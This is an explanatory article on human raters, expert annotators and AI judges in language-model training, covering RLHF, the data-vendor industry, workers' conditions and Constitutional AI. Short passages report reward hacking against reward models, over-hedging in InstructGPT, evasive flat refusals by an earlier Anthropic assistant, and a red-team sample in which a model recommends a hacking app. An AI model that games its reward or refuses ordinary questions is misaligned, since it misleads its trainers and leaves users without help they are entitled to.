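# Human raters, expert annotators and AI-generated feedback in the training of AI models

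## How human judgments train a language model

A rater is a person paid to compare, score or correct an AI model's answers. The developers of the best-known chatbots have trained their models on raters' judgments since 2022. Since 2024 they have also increasingly hired expert annotators, such as doctors, lawyers and mathematicians, who often write the tasks and grading criteria too. Many of these people work through data vendors, companies that recruit raters and sell their output to AI developers. Over the same years, language models became good enough to do much of the judging themselves, for less than a cent per judgment. Some people in the field therefore expect AI models to replace raters. Others expect a lasting need for experts, and a third group would keep a small sample of human judgments and leave the rest to AI models. People do several separate jobs in the training procedure,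 and some are much easier to hand over to AI models than others.

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text rather than responding to a user. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Before any further training, Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

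Much of that further training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that score highly on a scale learned from human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to turn its text predictor, GPT-3, into InstructGPT in three stages. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

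### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

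Before anyone compares replies, a rater writes the reply that a good assistant would give to a prompt. If the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, the rater might write that Cyril Ramaphosa has been president since 2018. The developer collects thousands of such replies and trains the raw model to predict them token by token, as it learned to predict text before, except that only errors in predicting the reply count. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate people who answer questions.

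Training by imitation alone is limited because good replies are slow and expensive to write, and for tone, politeness or safety there is often no single correct reply to imitate. Liu and colleagues observe that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and the rest of the method depends on this. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to a prompt, A and B, and a rater picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference comparison. Lambert points out that even if both answers are wrong, the comparison still carries information about which is less wrong, clearer or safer.

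A company cannot put a rater beside the model for the millions of answers it will produce in training, so it trains a substitute. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model in which the developer has replaced the last layer, the one that outputs words, with one that outputs a single number. To learn from comparisons it needs a rule that connects two numbers with a choice, and nearly everybody uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the answers the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

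$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater actually chose:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the reward model implies a 69% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, and the reward model's parameters are corrected more strongly. Over many thousands of comparisons, these corrections teach the reward model to give higher scores to answers that raters tend to like. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%. Ouyang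 and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point themselves, and they shifted the scale so that the replies written by their raters averaged 0.

The formula assumes that each answer has a single hidden strength and that raters' choices measure it with random error. It therefore treats two raters with consistently different tastes as if they were one inconsistent rater. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, which seems fair, and it remains in use because it works well enough.

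In the last stage the language model receives fresh prompts, writes an answer to each, and gets the reward model's score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

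where $y$ is an answer that $\pi$ writes to the prompt $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its answers have drifted from those of the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate from limited data. Without it, the training can push the language model towards answers that exploit the estimate's mistakes and please nobody.

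Raters take no part in this stage, but their earlier judgments still affect how the model behaves. InstructGPT, for example, hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may have favored hedged answers, which trained the reward model to score hedging highly and the language model, in turn, to hedge.

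### InstructGPT's forty raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor. It chose them with a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers. The researchers compared both with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates then wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers wanted these to average about 6 out of 7. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers kept the team small so that they could answer questions in a shared chat room and revise the instructions when something was unclear.

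The contractors' work went into two training sets. One held about 13,000 prompts with written replies. The contractors wrote roughly nine in ten of those prompts, because hardly anybody was sending instructions to GPT-3 yet. The other held about 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, and four in five of those prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 customer prompts, without human labels.

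To collect more comparisons from each sitting, Ouyang and colleagues showed a rater between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. They do not give the total number of pairs, but say it exceeded the number of prompts by an order of magnitude. At 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, the total would be between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Pairs from one ranking closely resemble each other, so a count of pairs overstates the amount of independent human judgment. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they fed it all the pairs from a prompt as one unit. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

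Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed.

Ouyang and colleagues split their forty raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the one left out. The reward models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices they had been trained on. This small difference suggests that a few dozen people are enough to capture the preferences of others like them. But the raters left out had passed the same test and followed the same instructions as the rest, so the experiment is weak evidence about the preferences of a cardiologist, or of users in a country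 where OpenAI hired nobody. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and that their own preferences also influenced the model. For instance, they asked raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the finished model.

### Why developers buy comparisons again

A reward model learns to distinguish the kinds of answers that appeared in its comparisons. Pairs like the South African one teach it to score the right name above the wrong one. If a later model never gets the name wrong, its answers differ in other ways, such as how much they hedge or how long they run. The old pairs contain little information about those differences, so the scores become guesses where the new model needs guidance. Developers therefore try to collect comparisons "on-policy", meaning on answers from the model in training or a close relative of it.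 Ouyang and colleagues already described the procedure as a loop in which developers collect new comparisons on the best current model, train a new reward model on them, and then train a new language model. However, most of their own comparisons came from the fine-tuned models, and only some came from models that had been through reinforcement learning.

It is uncertain how strict the requirement is. Lambert treats it as a working assumption and concedes that the need is "not well documented". He cites research in which on-policy comparisons worked better than popular datasets pooled from many models. He also takes the repeated rounds of RLHF in published accounts of early Claude models and Meta's Llama 2 as a sign that the companies found the same. Written replies do not become outdated in this way, since a developer can use them to train any raw model. Developers keep collecting new comparisons,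 which is one reason demand for raters has not ended with each finished model.

Lambert, who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI and at Hugging Face, a company that distributes them, describes what one purchase involves. The buyer first has to find a vendor. Vendors have a limited number of people to organise, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to win the account. The buyer and vendor then agree on a long document of instructions that sets out priorities and corner cases. For mathematics and programming, the buyer has to reserve raters weeks ahead.

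A small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with a delivery each week. The buyer uses the early batches mostly to find out where the raters misread the instructions or where the instructions were bad, and expects to discard a larger share of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should visibly improve the model. Deliveries continue even if they don't, and a team without its training software and tests in place can end up paying for judgments on answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

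This is one practitioner's account of a market in which few participants publish anything, and he warns that larger contracts can look different. He puts the price of a single human preference label at about $1 to more than $10. At those rates, $500,000 buys roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, before any are discarded.

### Where a person can be replaced

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model in the last stage of training with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution or whether a piece of software passes its tests. The reward from such a check is called a verifiable reward, and it removes the need for the comparisons used to train a reward model. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, dates the method's name to that project in autumn 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its reasoning model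 R1. People still have to supply problems with reliable solutions or tests, and the method does not directly apply to tasks such as writing a letter of condolence. DeepSeek returned to reward models for general preferences in R1's final round of training.

AI feedback is used where a judgment is needed but does not have to come from a human. A language model prompted or trained as a judge reads the prompt and both answers and picks the better one, and its choice enters the dataset in place of a human rater's. The formula, loss and reinforcement learning that follow can stay the same, and the procedure is then called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge may work from a constitution, which is a written list of principles, or from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one task. According to Lambert, models became reliable enough for this with the GPT-4 generation, and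 an AI judgment costs less than $0.01, at least a hundred times less than a human rater's.

| Point in the pipeline | What a person does | What can take the person's place |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Writes questions and tasks | Prompts from users; prompts that a model generates from a few examples |
| Replies to imitate | Writes a good answer | Answers from a stronger model |
| Comparisons | Picks the better answer | An AI judge; in some fields an automatic check |
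| Scores during reinforcement learning | Nothing directly: the reward model stands in | A verifiable reward, which also removes the need for comparisons |
| Grading the finished model | Rates its answers | An AI judge, working with tests and reference answers that people have made |

AI has replaced people most in writing the replies that models are trained on. InstructGPT learned from about 13,000 replies, nearly all written by contractors, while Tülu 3 learned from about a million, mostly written by other language models. Lambert thinks AI has largely replaced people in this work, except on the hardest reasoning problems. He finds the picture mixed for comparisons. In academic experiments, AI judgments work about as well as human ones for training, but the leading companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and they have not disclosed the proportion of human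 to AI judgments in their latest models.

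## Who the raters and expert annotators are, what they do and what they earn

Mercor, a data vendor in San Francisco, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Lora Kelley. That averages about $133 each. The $4 million is the company's own figure, and the average covers very different workdays, since a banker may bill eight hours while another contractor waits for a task and gets none. By comparison, OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT (2022).

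One of the fullest accounts of this workforce is *You Could Be Next*, for which the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. The Verge and New York Magazine published it in March 2026, and *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) carries it in Chinese. Dzieza reports that, by Mercor's count, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a week. If the $4 million a day goes to these same people, fewer than 30,000 share it on any one day, and those who do work earn more than $133 each on average.

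### From crowd workers to specialists

For the first chatbots, vendors mostly needed people who could read and write well. Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of them to write what a helpful assistant would say and to grade the model's best answers. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, writes that most of Surge's competitors use workers in poorer countries and pay them $5 an hour.

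Cheap labels could be wrong even when the workers were careful. Google had workers in India sort Reddit posts by emotion. When Surge relabelled the posts in 2022, it judged 30% of the original labels severely wrong. One sarcastic post, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite", was labelled "love". Surge sells the more expensive alternative, so its 30% figure deserves some suspicion, but the example shows that even ordinary labelling can depend on knowing a particular culture.

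Mercor began in 2023 as a staffing agency that used language models to read CVs and interview engineers abroad. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to Feedbagel's *How AI Startups Like Mercor Are Capitalizing on the AI Data Boom*. Mercor changed its business because so many AI developers then came to it for professionals to produce training data.

Reasoning models spread this demand from programming to other professions. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train such models largely with verifiable rewards. These rewards work well in programming, where a computer can run the code to test it, but a computer can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement that way. Chatbots trained on raters' scores had also become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable,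 and Dzieza describes a growing worry in the industry that progress would level off. AI companies responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to describe good work in their fields in enough detail for an AI judge to grade answers by it.

As models improved, raters also needed more knowledge to judge their answers usefully. Most people who can look up the president of South Africa can't find the error in a page of combinatorics. Because a model learns little from problems it can already solve, vendors need people who can write problems it gets wrong.

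According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025), Mercor's chief executive saw demand moving again by June 2025, this time from academics to working doctors, lawyers and bankers who could test models on the tasks of their own jobs. Foody has a commercial interest in this demand because he sells access to such people, but the job adverts fit his description. Vendors have since looked for chefs, archivists, private detectives, police sergeants and wildlife conservation scientists. One advert asked for an expert in the humour of North Americans in early to middle adolescence who could explain the jokes in clear, logical language.

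### Who takes the work

Many of the people in these accounts started this work after losing other work. Katya, whose name Dzieza changed, was a freelance journalist and then a content marketer, until AI automated much of the marketing. Chris drafted episodes of an unscripted television show and later learned that the production company was using ChatGPT for the drafts. Peter Valdes-Dapena spent more than 20 years as an automotive journalist, lost his job in 2024 and applied for full-time jobs for months without success, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which reposts a Wall Street Journal article.

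The job market gives vendors plenty of such applicants. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, found in August 2025 that employers were posting over 16% fewer jobs than a year before, while each job drew 26% more applications. Handshake started a business the same year that places job seekers in AI training work.

Journalists tend to find people with a story to tell, so these cases probably overstate how many annotators have lost work to automation. Bianet, a Turkish news site, also describes recent graduates with advanced degrees and employees who annotate in the evenings after their full-time jobs.

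Applicants to Mercor sit a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent that has read their CV and asks follow-up questions. They can retake it up to three times, according to Contrary Research. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of candidates. After her interview, Katya had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her own computer.

### What they do all day

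On Katya's first project, several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed rubric. A task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others apply them to a chatbot's answers. Some annotators also write out every step they took to reach their ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot reasoning.

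AI companies sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their model cannot yet do. Annotators then have to write "stumpers", requests that make the model fail, and finding them takes time and some ingenuity. A model that answers advanced physics questions may still recommend changing trains between two lines that don't connect.

The most elaborate projects simulate whole offices. Mercor puts lawyers, consultants or bankers into teams with their own email accounts and calendars and asks them to act out a business scenario, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A team may produce a hundred or more documents. One worker recalled working on this for 16 hours a day, several days in a row. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model working inside the simulated company fails. Workers guessed that hundreds or thousands of people were involved, because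 one team's name identified it as management consulting world number 133.

Plenty of the work still needs no professional knowledge. Ernest, a former online tutor whose employer replaced him with a chatbot, listened to one-minute conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each speaker started and stopped. An aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking for a fitness plan while clattering pots in his kitchen. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist says she anonymised images and flagged incorrect language in Urdu and English for the vendor Invisible Technologies. She worked on commission, so her pay depended on how many tasks she could get and finish.

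### One mathematics task, and what it pays

Outlier is Scale AI's platform for language-model work. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes what a friend, R, did there while studying mathematics and philosophy at a British university. circe trains language models for a living, sometimes on the kind of data R produced. The mathematical example below is invented and much easier than anything R would have submitted.

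1. The mathematician writes a problem that has a single, complete final answer. For example: how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? The answer is 400.
2. The model receives the answer and tries to write a solution that leads to it. Suppose it writes that 500 of the numbers are divisible by 2 and 200 by 5, so 700 are divisible by at least one of them, which leaves 300.
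3. The mathematician marks the first wrong line. Here that is the 700, because the 100 multiples of 10 belong to both groups. The 300 is wrong too, but only because it follows from the 700.
4. The mathematician writes the correct line: 500 + 200 − 100 = 600.
5. The model tries again from that point, keeping the corrected line and everything before it. The two of them repeat this until the whole solution is right, which typically takes up to three or four corrections.

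Other mathematicians on the platform must also approve the problem and its answer. The finished record includes the location of the mistake and the correct step, so it contains much more information than a preference comparison.

Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but R earned less. Half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If the model solved a problem quickly, Outlier classed it as too easy and paid nothing for the time R had spent on it. He had also done two hours of unpaid onboarding. Someone who worked ten hours, half of them on reviews, and lost one writing hour to problems that turned out too easy would earn $200 for writing and $125 for reviewing, or $32.50 an hour. Including the two hours of onboarding, the rate falls to about $27. These numbers are illustrative and based on one person's account, but the gap between the advertised and actual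 rates doesn't depend much on the details.

R still earned more than he had as a tutor, until he received a message that Outlier had deactivated his account for a violation it could not specify.

### What the vendors take in, and what they keep

Vendors' revenue figures are easy to misread because they can include the experts' pay. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in September 2025 that Mercor's annualised revenue had risen from $100 million in March to over $450 million. That figure was the total customers paid, a large part of which Mercor passed on to the experts. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* includes the defence that audit firms recommend counting revenue this way and that Surge and Scale do so too.

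The best figures for Mercor are in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on financial documents its reporters saw. Mercor took in $614 million gross in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. Bianet gives an annualised rate of roughly $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. The two accounts are compatible, because an annualised rate projects recent sales over a whole year and Mercor was growing fast.

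Mercor keeps roughly a little over a quarter of the $2 billion it receives from customers, since payments of $4 million a day come to about $1.46 billion a year. It has to cover its own costs, including AI, out of that share. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

The estimate is uncertain, though. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites an earlier Bloomberg figure of more than $2 million a day paid to contractors. That would be about $730 million a year, almost all of what customers were paying at the $760 million annual rate. Either the two figures come from different months or the daily figure is not an average over all days.

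| Vendor | Workers | Latest revenue figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 30,000 at work in a week; claims over 5 million in its network | $614 million gross in the first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI, through DataAnnotation | More than 1 million in 50 countries | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI, through Outlier | Claims over 700,000 graduates | $870 million in 2024 |
| Handshake | Recruits from 18 million students and alumni | Nearly $1 billion a year gross, at the rate reached in 2026 |
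| Turing | A pool of over 3 million developers | About $300 million a year |
| micro1 | Not disclosed | $500 million a year gross, at the rate of August 2026 |

Handshake's revenue stood at $550 million in January 2026, compared with $5–10 million a year earlier, according to The Information. Contrary Research compiled the figures for Surge, Turing and micro1, and the revenue figure for Scale. Market researchers' estimate that all data labelling is worth $2.6 billion in 2026 looks far too low, since Mercor and Handshake alone were billing at a rate of about $3 billion a year. Adding up the revenue column would not give the industry's size, because the figures cover different years and two vendors may count the same dollars when one hires through the other, as Scale did through Mercor in 2024.

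The worker counts are even less comparable, because the large ones are the number of people a vendor could call on. Foody writes of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models", but the 30,000 at work in a week are 0.6% of that. Surge's 2024 revenue divided by its million workers is $1,200 each for the year, before Surge takes its share, so most of them must be doing very little.

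Hourly pay varies by a factor of ten or more. In August 2026 DataAnnotation, the subsidiary through which Surge hires, advertised $25 to $50 for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) mentions professionals who earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor offered generalists $16 an hour on a large project in November 2025. All of these rates apply to hours of approved work, which can differ from the hours a person spends working.

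### A handful of customers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Surge relies on similar customers. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year. Most of these customers also buy from Surge's rivals, so they can easily move work from one vendor to another.

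In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, all competitors of Meta, quickly ended their contracts with Scale. Much of the work went to Mercor and Surge, though some briefly returned to Scale after a data breach at Mercor in March 2026.

The Information calls the vendors important but "not absolutely crucial", and notes that their customers have cut spending at times. The vendors seem to agree, since they are looking hard for other buyers. Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the business, increasingly serves Chinese model builders. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese customers too. In November 2026, when Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, Foody described its future as selling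 tests and training data to ordinary companies that want their own AI agents.

### Working conditions

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and in-depth interviews with 15. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A worker with the median wage and paid hours who also waited eight hours a week without pay would earn less than $12 an hour overall.

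A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Most also reported problems that could affect the quality of the data. Eighty-seven percent regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those whose tasks had time estimates thought the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately.

A sample of 160 people, gathered by a union and a campaigning organisation, can't establish how common these conditions are across the country. It included people who rate search results for Google, so the $15 figure doesn't show what a lawyer at Mercor earns. The evidence here includes no survey of similar size on expert annotators, and the best evidence about them comes from journalists' interviews.

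The workers in those interviews describe better pay but much of the same insecurity. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Her second project released work at unpredictable times, and when a manager announced new tasks, everybody in the project's chat channel dropped what they were doing to grab some. Her third project was like the first, except that she also had to make the model fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that projects demand more as they go on, while the time limits shrink and the pay falls.

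Victoria, a communications consultant who spoke to Bianet under a pseudonym, went from 20 paid hours a week to a total of three in her last two weeks. The client had cut the time allowed for each task, and the vendor had tripled the number of people on the project. Another interviewee, Deniz, had worked on a project at the Russian company Yandex for two years when his team of 30 learned by email that it was over.

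Workers can wait into the night for tasks. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a passage in which workers rejoice at a 7 p.m. announcement that new work is coming. One asks how long the tasks will last, and another replies, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." Nobody tells them, and they exchange tips for staying awake.

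Mercor times its contractors with Insightful, a program that tracks everything they do on their computers. The company may deduct minutes that the program classes as unproductive. Chris noticed that colleagues who admitted to running over time tended to disappear from the channel by the next day, so he began switching Insightful off while he read instructions and whenever a task ran long, and worked those minutes without pay. As a result, the recorded task times are too short, and a manager who uses them to set the next time limit will make it too short as well. Mercor says the software records hours correctly and catches contractors who use AI to do their work, which some do.

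Contractors usually don't know whose model they are training. Managers call the customer "the client", and projects have code names. Workers are so afraid of breaking their confidentiality agreements that they replace even the code names when they post on public forums, for example by calling a project named Raven "Poe".

### The dispute over employee status

Vendors generally treat these workers as independent contractors. According to Contrary Research, this saves Surge from paying for payroll taxes, benefits, paid leave, severance and equipment for more than a million people, and lets it use as many or as few workers as a project needs. When the tasks stop coming, the workers lose that income. Lawyers for workers argue that companies that set workers' hours, monitor their screens and dictate their methods are employers, and so owe them the protections of employment law.

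In April 2026 Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about misclassified contractors, unpaid time in queues, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. Because Scale settled, no court had to decide whether its workers were employees. Surge is also being sued for misclassification. If it loses, it could have to make its contractors employees, which would remove most of its business model's cost advantage. Mercor's contractors filed at least seven class actions within weeks of the breach that exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026).

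### What workers like about it

Katya enjoyed her first project. She found working with the model interesting, the pay was good, and she said it felt like having a real job. R liked looking for questions the model would get wrong, and circe says that doing advanced mathematics at two in the morning doesn't feel like menial labour. Victoria felt a certain thrill as she watched her earnings rise on the dashboard in real time. Deniz spoke well of his team leaders until the email came. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which are critical of the industry, also found that workers value how flexible and accessible the work is.

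Some annotators carry on despite all this because they need the money. Chris had no other income, and he knows award-winning producers and directors who quietly support their families in the same way. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, said an Emmy-winning documentary director had compared the job to being handed a shovel and told to dig your own grave. Mimi needed the money and kept working. People complain mostly about how vendors run the projects. Much of this, including the unpaid onboarding, sudden cancellations and shrinking time limits, could change without making the work less useful to AI companies.

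### Job cuts, and whether AI graders caused them

In July 2025 Scale dismissed about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, along with 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive blamed changes in demand, while Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, points to the customers who had reportedly left after the Meta deal. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, five current and former contractors described pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding and dwindling work on Outlier around that time.

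Elon Musk's company xAI employed many of its annotators directly. In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of them, about a third of the team. xAI told staff in an email, which Business Insider obtained, that it would scale back its generalist "AI tutors" and hire specialists faster. The email did not mention AI graders. In public, the company promised to make the specialist team ten times as large.

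WIRED reported the same month that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters evaluate Google's AI products, had dismissed more than 200 people in at least two rounds. One of them asked why and was told only that the project was ramping down. WIRED had also seen internal documents that seemed to show GlobalLogic was using the raters' judgments to train a system to rate answers automatically. Of these cuts, only this one has a reported link to AI grading. The documents suggest that GlobalLogic intended to automate rating, but they don't establish that such a system had already taken over the dismissed raters' work.

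On November 11, 2025, Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta with thousands of workers. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, gives the official reason as "project scope changes". Mercor then offered the same people work on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mercor justified the lower rate by citing steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours, and one worker who accepted found the work functionally the same. AI had evidently not replaced these workers, since Mercor still wanted them at 24% lower pay. An abundance of applicants explains the pay cut better than the use of an AI judge does.

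circe expects human work to disappear by another route. Once a model has learned what a set of annotations teaches, nobody needs more annotations of that kind, and the improved model can generate similar data far more cheaply. The essay calls this "work that eats itself". Katya's projects fit the first half of the argument, since she had to find harder tasks as the models improved. The vendors' revenue fits the second half less well. If expert work were already using itself up, AI companies should have been spending less on it by 2026, and at Mercor they spent more in six months than in the whole year before. That growth could still end abruptly, because so much of it depends on a few companies that are also building the AI judges.

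## The case for replacing raters: AI models that judge answers by written principles

The simplest argument for replacing raters is that AI judges cost less. At Lambert's 2026 prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost a developer between $100,000 and $1 million with human raters and less than $1,000 with an AI judge.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made a similar calculation for 2023, when models cost more to run. Their judge read about 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, and they asked it about every pair twice. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, this came to $0.06 per pair. Having a person read the same text through Google Cloud's labelling service would have cost $0.67, about eleven times as much.

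The ratio has since grown to at least a hundred, though the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. Google's price was for simple classification. Lambert's example of a judge is GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a judge that reasons at length costs more. At 2023 prices, a judge that used 5,000 tokens of reasoning would have cost about $0.65 per pair, almost as much as the human rater. But the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling, while the cost of human labour, as Lambert points out, stays roughly constant.

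AI models also judge answers faster than people do. If a rater needs three minutes to compare two answers, 100,000 comparisons take 5,000 hours, or about three weeks for a team of 40, the size of OpenAI's team for InstructGPT. An AI judge can compare thousands of pairs at the same time. Speed matters most when the developer changes its mind about what a good answer is, because the raters then have to start again, while the developer can simply rerun the AI judge with a new prompt.

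A single model with a single prompt is also more consistent than forty people who each read the instructions a little differently. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have a lot of noise and little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Random errors largely cancel out over 100,000 comparisons, but a bias, such as a model's preference for its own answers, does not. Consistency is therefore an advantage only if the judge's standard is good.

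Finally, AI judges improve as language models do. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 judge pairs of summaries where a human rater had been confident of the better one. The smallest model agreed with the rater on 62.7% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the largest on 78.0%.

### Constitutional AI: sixteen principles in place of harm labels

A set of 100,000 comparisons implies some standard, but nobody can read them all and say what it is. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried writing the standard down. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers by using a short list of principles, the constitution, in place of human labels for harm.

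Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm, tended to answer sensitive questions with a flat "I can't answer that". Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, so the model learned to give them. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would engage with such questions and explain its objections when it refused.

Before training anything, Anthropic's researchers tested whether language models could judge answers, using 438 comparisons they had written and ranked themselves. Larger models chose the better answer more often, and all of them improved when they reasoned before choosing. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did nearly as well as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the researchers expected larger models to match it.

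The starting point was a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and a language model generated another 140,335. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then ask the model to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises the user against hacking the wifi.

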